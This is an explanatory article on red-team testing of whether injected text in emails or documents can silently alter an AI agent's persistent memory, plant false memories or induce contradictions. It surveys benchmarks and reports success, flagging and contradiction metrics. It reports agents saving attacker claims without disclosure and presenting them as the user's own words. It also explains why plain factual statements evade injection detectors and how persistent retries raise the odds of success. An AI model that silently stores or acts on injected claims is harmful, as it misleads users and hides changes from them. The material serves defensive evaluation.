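# Testing whether prompts can silently change an AI agent's memory or make it contradict itself

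## How text can change what an agent remembers

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Each session starts with an empty context window (the text the model can read while it works), so the user has to repeat anything the model still needs to know. This is inconvenient in a chatbot and more so in an agent, which is a language model that can use tools to read email, edit files or search the web on someone's behalf. Developers therefore give agents persistent memory, which is information that an agent stores in one session and can use in later ones.

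An agent's memory can also preserve text written by people other than its user. An agent that reads its user's email and keeps notes may copy something from an email into the notes, and a month later it may rely on that note as if the user had dictated it. Security researchers now test whether outside text can change a stored record without the user noticing, make the agent contradict itself, or plant a claim that the agent later presents as a genuine memory.

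### Writing, retrieving and using

Memory involves three operations. The agent writes when it saves something from the current session to the store. It retrieves when it loads stored text into the context window of a later session. It uses a memory when the retrieved text affects an answer or an action. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds phases for storage, sharing between agents and deletion, but most tests need only writing, retrieval and use.

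Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, put the cycle into two short formulas. Call the contents of memory after session *t* M*ₜ*, the user's request x*ₜ*, and the full record of the session τ*ₜ*. Before the session the system retrieves some context c*ₜ*, and afterwards it updates the memory:

c*ₜ* = ρ(M*ₜ₋₁*, x*ₜ*)

M*ₜ* = U(M*ₜ₋₁*, τ*ₜ*)

Here ρ stands for whatever search method the memory system uses, and U for whatever it does to update itself, such as extracting facts or merging old notes. The important term is τₜ, which contains the user's request, the agent's reply, and every email, file and web page that the agent's tools returned along the way. All of this goes into U together. Unless the developer has built in a way to mark who wrote what, U handles a stranger's sentence the same way it handles the user's.

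Some part of the system has to select what to keep. This memory writer may be the agent itself or a separate program. The memory can take several forms.

The simplest form of memory is a text file that loads at the start of each session. Claude Code, a coding agent, works this way. According to Anthropic, the user writes instruction files, Claude adds its own notes, and the index of those notes loads at the start of every conversation, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. Text loaded this way is in the model's context from the start, whether or not it is relevant.

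In a searchable database, by contrast, a record has no effect until a search retrieves it. The personal agent OpenClaw indexes its daily notes and searches them by both meaning and exact keywords, according to its *Memory overview*. Other systems store extracted facts, linked notes, or graphs of how people and things are related. Yang and colleagues tested five such designs and found all of them vulnerable to poisoning, though to very different degrees.

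A separate program can also write summaries to memory in the background. ChatGPT has a process that goes through past chats and revises what the system has stored about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives a harmless example in which a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went there in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the company's coding agent, Codex, extracts and consolidates memories only after a conversation has been idle for a while. If the write happens after the reply, the reply can't disclose it, and a tester who inspects the memory too early will find it unchanged.

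Many products mix these forms. OpenClaw has all three.

### Prompt injection, and why memory makes it last

A prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although its author has no authority to give one. This can happen because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text, with no firm boundary between them. In a direct injection, the author types the text into the conversation, as when a customer gives a shop's chatbot an order that only the shop's owner may give. An indirect injection arrives in a document, email or web page that the agent reads while doing another job, and its author never talks to the agent. In August 2026, the security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language model applications for the third year running, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite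 Limited Incidents* (2026) also notes that few incidents are on record.

If an agent has no memory, the damage normally ends with the session. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email containing a false claim that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores this false preference might leak every invoice from then on, even long after the email has left its context.

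*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel between prompt injection and cross-site scripting, an old web security problem in which a website passes an attacker's code to a visitor's browser, which runs it. In the reflected version, the code is part of a request, often a link, and the site includes it only in the response to that request. In the stored version, the site saves the code, perhaps as a comment under an article, and sends it to everyone who later opens the page. An ordinary indirect injection resembles the reflected version, while one that reaches memory resembles the stored version because it can act again whenever the agent loads the record.

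The parallel is imperfect because a browser runs saved code exactly as it stands, whereas a memory writer may shorten a sentence, reword it, merge it with something else or drop it. Rewording can weaken an injected claim or strengthen it. Lin and colleagues point out that a summariser authorised to edit the memory can turn a tentative remark into an apparent fact. They also explain that memory attacks are hard to catch as they happen because the suspicious text comes in during one session and the odd behaviour appears in another, perhaps weeks later. A detector that examines one exchange at a time therefore never has both to compare.

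### Three things a probe can aim at

A probe is a test input, together with any follow-up questions, designed to reveal one specific failure. Suppose a user, Mara, tells her agent that her dentist's appointment is on Tuesday, and the agent stores this. Later, someone with no connection to the dentist emails her to say the appointment is on Thursday, and Mara asks the agent to summarise her inbox.

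Suppose the record afterwards reads "Thursday" and the summary didn't mention the change. That is a silent alteration, a change to stored memory that the agent's visible reply does not disclose. Instead of overwriting the Tuesday record, the agent might silently delete it or add a second appointment that doesn't exist.

How easily a user can notice a memory change depends partly on the product. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, assume a user who reads the agent's replies but sees neither its tool calls nor its reasoning, and who rarely opens the memory. They count an attack as successful only if the agent stores the false record, the visible reply doesn't reveal it, and the record later affects what the agent does. If any of these conditions fails, Mara either has a chance to undo the damage or never suffers any. Their assumption about the user is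 reasonable for agents that check an inbox on a schedule while the user is away, but it fits other products less well. Claude Code, for instance, displays a notice such as "Saved 2 memories", according to Anthropic. The notice gives the number of memories but not their content, so a tester should decide beforehand whether it counts as disclosure. Claude's settings page lists everything it remembers by topic, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, while the summary that ChatGPT displays may leave things out, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

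Now suppose the agent keeps both days. When Mara asks when she is seeing the dentist, it answers "Tuesday", but when she asks what is on for Thursday, it answers "the dentist". This is an induced contradiction, a set of answers or records that cannot all be true of the same time. The time matters because people move appointments. If Mara had changed the day herself, an old note with Tuesday and a new one with Thursday would be an accurate history. Memory files make contradictions easy to produce, and Anthropic warns users that if two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. A clean overwrite produces no contradiction within the memory. The agent wrongly answers Thursday every time, so a test that checks only for inconsistency would miss the error.

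The last aim concerns where the claim came from. Mara asks how the agent knows about Thursday, and it replies that she told it. The agent now has a false memory, a stored record of something that the user never said or that never happened. The memory would be false even if the dentist had in fact moved the appointment to Thursday, because Mara never told the agent so. To detect this, a tester needs the record's content and its provenance, meaning who made the claim and how it reached the memory.

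Provenance also distinguishes an attack from a legitimate update. An email from the dentist's office might change Tuesday to Thursday in exactly the same words as an attack, and Mara would probably want the agent to record the change. A defence that blocked every such change would be safe but of little use, because it would also block legitimate updates.

### One attempt, from start to finish

A red-team test is one in which people play the attacker, with permission, to find a system's failures before a real attacker does. Researchers normally run it on made-up data. Gadgil and colleagues built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, complete with project notes and financial summaries, and defined each experiment by the starting state, the harmless task, the injected text, the memory file that holds it, and a trial number. The trial number is there because an agent can behave differently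 on two identical runs. One run of one probe from a defined starting state is an attempt. With Mara's appointment it goes like this:

1. The tester sets the starting memory, so that it contains the Tuesday record and nothing left over from an earlier attempt, and saves a copy.
2. The tester delivers the probe. The agent gets an everyday job, such as summarising the inbox, and the email about Thursday is among the messages.
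3. Once any background program has finished, the tester compares the memory with the saved copy.
4. The tester reads the reply, looking for any mention of the change and any warning about the email.
5. The tester opens a new session and asks when the appointment is, and perhaps how the agent knows.

The comparison in step 3 is difficult because the text may have been reworded when it was saved. Yang and colleagues use a judge model, a language model that scores outcomes, to classify each result as an exact copy, a reworded version that keeps the meaning, a fragment, or nothing. Step 5 needs a new session because the original session's context window still contains the email. An answer of "Thursday" there might come from the email rather than from memory. Gadgil and colleagues sometimes also put an unrelated task between two probes to see whether the injected text survives when the agent tidies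 its files.

Comparing the results of each step can show where an attempt failed. If the memory contains "Thursday" but the agent answers "Tuesday" in the new session, the write succeeded, but the agent failed to retrieve the memory or to use it. Testers decide in advance how many times to repeat the attempt, which is called the attempt budget, and calculate rates from the outcomes.

### Four routes into memory

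*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic account of how outside text gets into memory. It distinguishes four write channels by what triggers the write and what determines its content.

| Channel | What sets off the write | What settles the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | An instruction to store something | The instruction itself |
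| Standing policy | New content that seems to fit a general rule, for example to save whatever is relevant | The model's judgement of what fits the rule |
| Compaction (condensing a long conversation) | The context window fills up, or the session ends | The summarising prompt and the model's summary |
| Experience turned into a skill | A finished task that looks worth repeating | The agent's judgement that the steps are reusable |

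Only the explicit channel requires text that looks like a command. In the other three, the memory writer infers what to keep, so a plain statement about a Thursday appointment may be enough. A skill poses a further risk because it is a procedure the agent will later carry out.

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark around these channels, MPBench, with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. After the agent finishes a task, they check its memory for the injected instruction or a paraphrase of it. They then ask a related question in a new session and check whether the answer reflects the instruction. They ran two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. On average, the injected instruction reached memory in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on Hermes. Among the cases where it reached memory, it affected the later session in 17.40% on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes.

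Those later figures cover only the cases in which the write had succeeded, so they are not the chance of an attack working from end to end. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end rate of roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both used the same model, so the gap has to come from the software around it. Hermes stored things more readily and gave the model a copy of its memory at the start of every session, whereas the OpenClaw version under test retrieved memories only when the agent ran a search.

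The study also tested four existing defences against prompt injection. The best of them, used off the shelf, detected 67.67% of the attacks overall and 42.5% of those with no visible sign of an instruction. Dash and colleagues argue persuasively that these tools miss attacks because they look for text that resembles a command, and a false statement of fact doesn't resemble one. The words "the appointment is on Thursday" don't show whether the dentist or a stranger wrote them. The researchers argue for checks when the agent writes to memory, because the system can still check then where a claim came from and whether that source is allowed to change the record.

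Some developers have moved in that direction. OpenClaw now describes provenance records for its memory files and a background process that keeps untrusted material out of long-term memory. The MPBench figures can't be used to assess either. OpenAI says Codex has a setting that excludes any conversation involving web search or other external tools from memory generation. This is a blunt measure because it also excludes whatever the user said in those conversations.

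The MPBench rates also come from only one model, and for email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text in a labelled block, whereas a deployed agent would have fetched it with a tool. Gadgil and colleagues, working with Claude Code and Codex on four different models, found it difficult to use outside text to get an agent to overwrite its own memory files. This was only an initial exploration, so it is weak evidence that those agents are safe, but it is a decent reason not to assume that one agent's write rate applies to another.

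## What exploit success, flagging and contradiction rates measure

A write rate is one of several numbers a test can produce, and researchers don't agree on what to call them. Dash and colleagues count an "attack success" when the injected instruction reaches memory. Yang and colleagues count one when the attack works in the session that delivered it, before memory plays any part. Both groups also report a "retrieval success rate", but Yang and colleagues only require the false record to be among the text loaded into a later session, while Dash and colleagues require the agent's answer to reflect it. The two groups' rates therefore can't be compared directly, even when they share a name.

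No published protocol seems to report exploit success, flagging and contradiction together, so the definitions below combine measures from separate studies. Zhang and colleagues measure whether an attack writes to memory, stays hidden and takes effect, but not whether it causes contradictions. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) measures whether poisoning succeeds and whether agents accept genuine updates, but it scores how agents resolve contradictions only on histories without attacks.

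### One hundred attempts

Suppose a tester runs the probe about Mara's dentist 100 times, each time from the same starting memory. (The numbers are invented.) In 20 attempts the agent stores the false Thursday record. In 3 of those 20 it warns Mara that the email looks suspicious, in 5 it mentions that it has saved something but gives no warning, and in 12 it tells her nothing. In the other 80 the false record never reaches memory. The agent gives a warning in 50 of these and none in 30.

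The tester also does 100 control runs, which are the same except that the inbox contains no attack. The tester then tries 50 legitimate updates, in which Mara or the dentist's office really changes something. The agent contradicts itself after 12 of the 100 attack attempts and 4 of the 100 control runs. It flags 10 of the 50 legitimate updates.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | In the example |
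|---|---|---|---|
| Write rate | Attempts that store the false record | All attempts | 20/100 = 20% |
| Silent alteration rate | Attempts that change memory without the visible reply disclosing it | All attempts | 12/100 = 12% |
| Exploit success rate | Attempts that achieve the probe's stated aim | All attempts | 20% or 12%, depending on the aim |
| Flagging rate | Attempts in which the agent or a monitor gives a warning | All attempts | 53/100 = 53% |
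| Flagging rate among writes | Attempts that store the false record and also produce a warning | Attempts that store the false record | 3/20 = 15% |
| Contradiction rate | Eligible attempts that end in a contradiction | All eligible attempts | 12/100 = 12% |
| False-alarm rate | Legitimate updates that the agent or monitor flags | All legitimate updates | 10/50 = 20% |

The exploit success rate depends on what the tester counts as success. The rate is 20% if the aim is to get "Thursday" into memory, and 12% if the aim is to do so without the agent telling Mara. If the false record must also mislead her later, the rate can't be calculated from the counts above, because they don't cover what happens after the write. A tester who chooses the aim after seeing the results can choose which rate to report.

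Silent alteration also includes changes the attacker didn't want. If the agent deletes the Tuesday record without storing the Thursday one, the attack has failed, but Mara has still lost her appointment. One set-up in *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) uses one scorer to check whether the memory writer saved anything new and another to check whether what it saved matches the attacker's claim. Together they distinguish off-target writes from successful ones, but neither would detect a deletion. In the example, every change to memory stores the Thursday record, as the attacker intended.

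The 53% flagging rate is misleading because 50 of the 53 warnings came in attempts that failed anyway. The agent warned Mara about only 3 of the 20 attempts that worked. Of the 47 attempts without a warning, 17, more than a third, left the false record in the agent's memory. A developer could raise the flagging rate to 83% by getting the agent to warn in the other 30 failed attempts, and all 12 silent alterations would remain. Separate flagging rates for attempts that wrote the false record and attempts that didn't are much more informative.

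### From the write to the later answer

Let N be the number of attempts and W the number in which the agent stores the false record. Let R be the number in which a later session also retrieves that record, and U the number in which the record then affects an answer or action. The end-to-end rate is U/N, which breaks down like this:

U/N = W/N × R/W × U/R

The first factor is the write rate. The other two are conditional rates, calculated only from attempts that passed the previous stage. Conditional rates help a developer find the weak stage, but they are a poor guide to how likely an attack is to work.

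These numbers can differ widely, as they do for two of the six models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested. The figures are for false memories meant to make an agent take a harmful action, in tests where the model controls its own memory and the later request is on a related topic. The last row is the product of the other three.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Written, as a share of attempts | 6.5% | 88.5% |
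| Retrieved, as a share of stored memories | 94% | 95% |
| Used, as a share of retrieved memories | 60% | 80% |
| Estimated end-to-end rate | 3.7% | 67.3% |

The two models are fairly similar in the third row, but according to the last row, the attack is about 18 times as likely to work on DeepSeek V4-Pro as on the other model. Almost all of that difference comes from the memory write.

The last row is an estimate because Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages on a separate, fixed set of false memories. They did this because Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the action memories, too few to tell much about retrieval and use. However, the formula above is exact only when all the counts come from the same attempts. If a model readily acts on the same claims it readily stores, multiplying the separate rates gives too low a figure. This doesn't seem to have mattered much here, since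 the end-to-end rates the researchers report for this kind of memory run from 3.0% to 66.0% across the models.

How often an agent uses a false memory also depends on the follow-up question. The retrieval program that Pulipaka and colleagues used picked out false preferences and beliefs in 90% to 95% of cases when the later conversation was on a topic related to the false memory, and in 3% to 8% when the topic was unrelated. So a tester who asks Mara's agent about her dentist will get a very different use rate from one who asks it for a recipe, even with the same memory.

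Other studies divide the chain in similar ways. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an earlier attack, MINJA, whose creators claimed that it wrote to memory successfully in over 95% of cases and succeeded overall in over 70% on most datasets. *MemSecBench* (2026) reports an exploitation rate for only the cases where poisoning succeeded and an end-to-end rate for all cases. Gadgil and colleagues report attack success and persistence separately over ten trials, because an injected instruction can remain in a memory file even when the agent doesn't obey it.

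When a test has many later sessions, researchers can count successes by run or by task. Yang and colleagues report both for agents that each worked through a series of tasks after a single poisoned input. With the memory system Graphiti and untuned attack text, some form of the injected text reached memory in 98.39% of runs. It was retrieved in 33.43% of later tasks, and the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 23.21% of those tasks. The attack therefore succeeded in 7.76% of all later tasks, but 24.73% of runs contained at least one success.

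The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. On Letta, another memory system, the attack took effect in 15.30% of later tasks, about twice Graphiti's share, but it took effect at least once in only 16.67% of runs, well below Graphiti's share. The attack affected fewer runs on Letta but kept recurring in them. The share of runs is the better measure for an attack that leaks a password, because one leak is enough, while the share of tasks is probably the better measure of the damage when an attack makes an agent recommend a certain brand.

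The Graphiti figures also show that a write can succeed but have no effect. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the system had stored the injected text word for word, but its search returned short facts about relationships, which omitted the injected text.

### Warnings and announcements

An agent can announce that it has saved something without warning the user that an input or a record is suspect. In the example, this happened to Mara in 5 attempts. Those attempts don't count towards the flagging rate, because the agent gave her no reason to distrust the email. They also don't count as silent alterations, because she had a chance to look at what the agent had saved. A tester who accepts a bare count of saved memories as disclosure should report those cases separately from announcements that give the content, since the user needs to see the content to spot the error.

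Pulipaka and colleagues found both kinds of reply from Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it resisted an injection, it often told the user that the document contained an embedded instruction, which it would not follow. When it complied, it typically opened with "Memory saved!" and carried on with the task. Zhang and colleagues, who were interested in whether the attack stayed hidden, count both a warning and a save notice as failures of stealth. This makes sense for an attacker, who loses either way if the user investigates, but it would hide whether the agent recognised the attack, which matters most to a defender.

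An agent can also recognise an attack without telling the user. In traces that Pulipaka and colleagues published, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 noted in their reasoning that the document contained a suspicious instruction, declined to save anything, and gave the user an ordinary answer. This does not count as a flag by the agent under the definition used here, because the user never sees the reasoning. An alert from a monitor that reads the reasoning would count. When the user isn't warned, the hostile text stays in the document even if the write fails, and the agent may read it again.

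This kind of silence was common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 visibly refused in 284 of 678 failed attempts (41.9%), and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 478 (0.4%). These were undefended attempts to plant a false memory about the user's preferences or beliefs, in which the model controlled its own memory and saved nothing. The two rates are not fully comparable because the researchers pooled the failures of two attacks. The stronger attack almost always wrote to GPT-5.5's memory, so nearly all of that model's failures came from the weaker one, while Claude's included many from both. The researchers also counted replies blocked by a content filter as refusals. Counting blocked replies separately would better show whether users get a warning, since a blank screen doesn't explain what was wrong.

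### Three kinds of contradiction

Two records in Mara's memory contradict each other if one puts an appointment on Tuesday, the other puts the same appointment on Thursday, and both are marked as current. A tester has to read the memory to find the contradiction.

An answer contradicts a record if the memory contains only Tuesday and the agent tells Mara Thursday. Pulipaka and colleagues found roughly this kind of reply among failed writes. In 21 of 123 such cases (17.1%), DeepSeek V4-Pro repeated the attacker's claim as a fact about the user even though it had saved nothing. If the memory had contained the truth, the reply would have contradicted it. A contradiction shows that the answer or the record is false, but not which one. If the memory contains the false Thursday and the agent answers "Tuesday" because it has checked a calendar, the answer is right and the record is wrong.

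Two answers contradict each other if the agent says "Tuesday" when Mara asks when her dentist appointment is and "nothing" when she asks what is on for Tuesday. A tester can find such contradictions without access to the memory, so the contradiction rate is the only one of the three measures that works on a closed product. But it misses many faults. For example, if the search always retrieves the Thursday record and never the Tuesday one, the agent will answer consistently from a memory that contradicts itself.

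One attempt may produce all three. It should add one to the overall contradiction rate, with a separate count for each kind.

The denominator includes only eligible attempts, where the tester has everything needed for the comparison. If the agent declines to answer one of two questions, there is no pair of answers to compare. The tester should decide what makes an attempt eligible before the test, because dropping attempts can inflate the rate. All 100 attempts in the example were eligible, but if the tester had dropped 40 without contradictions, the same 12 contradictions would have given a rate of 20% instead of 12%.

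Whether two statements conflict also depends on time and context. If, on the 3rd, the dentist really does move Mara's appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, an agent that answers "Tuesday" on the 2nd and "Thursday" on the 4th is correct both times, but a scorer who sees the answers without their dates would call it inconsistent. Preferences can also differ by setting. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants brief replies for daily team meetings and detailed ones for design reviews.

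### Why the control runs matter

Agents contradict themselves even without an attack. They misread notes, merge two appointments into one, or answer differently on two identical runs. The 4 contradictions in 100 control runs estimate how often this happens, and the 8-point difference between the 4% control rate and the 12% attack rate estimates how much the attack added. With so few runs, chance could account for part of that difference. The tester also can't tell which of the 12 contradictions the attack caused, because the comparison is between two groups of runs. The example also has 12 silent alterations, but these may not have occurred in the same 12 attempts as the contradictions.

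A control run should differ from an attempt as little as possible. The simplest way to do this is to replace the hostile email with a harmless one of similar length and keep the starting memory, the task and the follow-up questions the same. If the tester removes the email instead, the agent has less to read, which could also change its behaviour.

The tester also needs to count the same outcome in both groups. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that ten agents completed between 91.21% and 97.12% of tasks correctly without adversarial memory, while poisoned memory moved their responses to the attacker's target in 54.67% to 66.87% of cases. Since the agents performed well without adversarial memory, general confusion is unlikely to explain the corrupted responses. The matching control figure would be how often the agents gave the attacker's answer with a clean memory. Subtracting the ordinary error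 rate from the corruption rate would be wrong, because an agent that fails a task on its own will usually give some other wrong answer.

### Legitimate updates and false alarms

An agent with a corrupted memory can still have a low contradiction rate, because a write that replaces the true record with a false one leaves the agent consistently wrong. If all 20 writes in the example had done this, the contradiction rate might have been no higher than in the control runs. An agent that kept both days would have a higher contradiction rate but would still have the true record. Reports should therefore give the write rate alongside the contradiction rate.

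A high flagging rate can be just as misleading. An agent that warns about every message and saves nothing would have a flagging rate of 100% and no silent alterations, but it would never learn that Mara had moved house. Hossain and colleagues include a baseline with no personal memory, which had a poisoning rate of 0% but also adopted 0% of genuine updates. Repair has the same problem, since wiping the whole memory removes a false record along with all the legitimate ones. *MemSecBench* therefore counts a repair as successful only if the false content is gone or harmless and all the required legitimate memories remain.

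Whether a false-alarm rate of 20% is tolerable beside a flagging rate of 53% depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose Mara's agent handles 100 legitimate updates for every two attacks. At these rates, she would get 20 false alarms and about one genuine warning, and she would probably stop reading the warnings. A test with 100 attacks and 50 legitimate updates can measure both rates, but it can't measure how common attacks are in her inbox.

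The tester should also record what the agent did with each update. An agent can flag a change and save it anyway, save it only after asking, or refuse it. It can also fail to save an update without flagging it, and the false-alarm rate doesn't count that error. So the 10 flags in the example don't show how many of the 50 updates the agent saved.

The updates have to be realistic as well. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether two of their defences interfered with direct requests to save something, and found that the models still complied at high rates. But a direct request from the user is the easiest kind of legitimate update, and an email from the dentist's real office would be a harder test.

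### Scoring by comparison, by model and by people

To score an attempt, a tester first compares the memory before and after. For a text file, this is easy and exact, and it catches deletions that a search for the injected claim would miss. But it also picks up irrelevant changes, such as a new timestamp or a tidied heading, and it doesn't show what the text means. For example, "Dentist Thurs" and "the dentist is no longer on Thursday" both contain the day, but only one of them is the attacker's claim.

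Most of these studies use a judge model to assess meaning, and its results depend heavily on the rules the researchers set. Yang and colleagues count even a fragment of the injected text as a successful write, so their write rates are somewhat generous. Pulipaka and colleagues had a judge rate how much a false memory influenced a conversation, from 1 (none) to 4. GPT-5.4 was affected in 21.0% of conversations if any influence counted, and in 16.0% if only strong influence did. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were 45.5% and 38.0%. *MemPoison* counts ambiguous answers separately rather than forcing them into success or failure.

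Judges also make mistakes, and these do the most harm when the outcome is rare. Let p be the true rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. The rate it reports is:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

A judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of case has s = 0.95 and f = 0.05. If the true write rate p is 20%, the judge reports a rate q of 23%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 2%, it reports 6.8%, more than three times too high, because most of the successes it reports are mistakes on the other 98% of cases. A tester who knows s and f can correct the figure with p = (q − f)/(s − f), but the correction is only as good as the estimates of s and f.

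Pulipaka and colleagues report that their judge agreed with people 97.5% of the time on whether an agent had acted on a false memory. Errors at that level hardly matter for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which acted on 89% of retrieved memories in related tasks, but they could matter for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which acted on 6% in unrelated tasks. Agreement was lower on conversations, with a weighted kappa of 0.73. Weighted kappa allows for agreement by chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

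Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna as both the judge and the main agent under test. A model that misreads a sentence when acting as the agent may well misread it the same way when judging. There is no sign that this distorted their results, but using a judge from a different developer would be an easy way to remove the doubt.

Researchers usually check a judge model against human raters, who also disagree with each other. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, a judge model chose the better of two replies and matched the majority of three human raters 87.4% of the time, while pairs of raters matched each other 91.2% of the time. Spotting a contradiction is a different task, so the exact numbers don't carry over, but they show that a judge can't be expected to reach 100%. A judge told to check whether a reply discloses the memory will find a mention in the last line of a long reply, but a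 user reading on a phone might miss it. Human raters who aren't told what to look for give a better idea of what a user would notice, and a more accurate judge model wouldn't change that.

People are too slow to score thousands of attempts, so researchers usually have them check a sample. Dash and colleagues validated their judge on a random sample. Random sampling is inefficient for rare outcomes. A random sample of 50 attempts from the example would contain about 6 silent alterations, too few to show how often the judge misses them. A better method is to have people check every attempt the judge called a silent alteration and a random sample of the rest. Researchers then weight that sample to represent all the remaining attempts when they estimate the error rates.

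## What a fixed number of attempts can show

Even with a perfect judge, a measured rate would be somewhat uncertain, because a test shows only a sample of what an agent might do. If the tester ran the 100 attempts on Mara's agent again, the false record might reach memory 14 or 27 times instead of 20. More attempts narrow the range of plausible rates, but only if they are different enough to add information.

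### Three ways to spend 100 attempts

A tester could use 100 attempts as a sampling budget by trying 100 different false claims on Mara's agent, once each. The share of claims the agent accepts estimates how often it accepts claims of that sort.

The tester could instead try up to 100 times to change one target, the dentist record. This retry budget shows whether a persistent attacker eventually succeeds in changing it. The tester could also use a preparation budget, rehearsing 99 times on a copy of the agent and then sending Mara's agent the email that worked best. Mara would then see only one email.

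Many tests combine the three. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report of test results published with the model, describes a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, which had trained it on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. The sampling budget was 40, the retry budget was 200, and the training was the preparation. Shade made 8,000 attempts on each model, but these give much less information about a new scenario than attempts at 8,000 different scenarios would.

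### From a count to a range

If every attempt has the same chance of success and none affects another, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. A confidence interval uses that number to estimate a range of plausible true success rates. If testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true rate.

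The Wilson interval is a common choice because it works fairly well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. With n attempts, an observed success rate p̂, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 49 successes in 56 attempts, the observed rate is 87.5% and the interval runs from about 76% to 94%. For the 20 writes in Mara's 100 attempts, it runs from 13% to 29%. A rate based on few cases is much less certain. Mara's agent warned her about 3 of the 20 attempts that wrote the false record. That rate is 15%, with an interval from 5% to 36%.

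*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested injected text in the result of an agent's first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call, with 20 attempts at each position. The attack succeeded 12 times at the first position, twice at the third, and never at the fourth or fifth. The drop from the first position to the fourth is convincing, but the drop from the third to the fourth is not, because the confidence intervals for those two success rates overlap (2.8% to 30.1% and 0% to 16.1%).

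A count of zero still allows for a true rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with one-sided 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 26% for 10 attempts, 19% for 14 and 3% for 100. For larger tests it is close to 3 divided by n. (It comes out a little below the top of the Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions.)

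Headlines about failed attacks tend to leave out how high the true success rate could still be. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. That rate would be good for one user, but an attacker who sent the same email to a thousand inboxes might succeed 23 times.

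### Why ten reruns are not ten probes

Suppose the tester writes 10 email templates and runs each 10 times, for 100 attempts in total. An agent that ignores a template once will probably ignore it again, so the later runs mostly show how consistently the agent responds to that template. They give little evidence of how it would handle a different one.

Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same template are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if every run of a template gives the same result. With m runs per template, the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information is roughly:

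n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With n = 100, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 100/5.5, or about 18. Zero successes would then give an upper bound of about 15%, five times the 3% bound for 100 independent attempts. If ρ were 1, there would be only 10 independent results, and the bound would be 26%.

A test with no successes can't be used to estimate ρ, because every template produced the same result. The tester has to take a value from an earlier test or show the bound for several values. In *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026), one memory system answered 14 different probes three times each with no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is 7% if all 42 answers are treated as independent, but 19% if only the probes are.

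Running 100 templates once each gives a better estimate of a rate than running 10 templates ten times each. Even 100 templates may be less varied than they look if one person wrote them all or a language model produced them from a single example. Reruns are still useful for checking whether a particular attack works every time or only occasionally.

### Success within k tries

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

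1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 tries and 63% in 100. This chance matters a good deal for persistent memory, because one successful write can persist however many other attempts fail. An attacker could email Mara once a week until an attempt succeeds.

The formula usually overestimates the risk when p is an average over different targets. Suppose half the records in a memory are easy to change, with a 50% chance per try, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. The average chance for a single try is 26%, which gives 95% for ten tries under the formula. The correct figure is 59%, because ten tries would change nearly all the easy records but only 18% of the hard ones.

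Published results show the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives a close 38% for ten attempts but a far too high 99% for 100. Some targets probably resist almost everything in the benchmark, so extra attempts on them rarely succeed.

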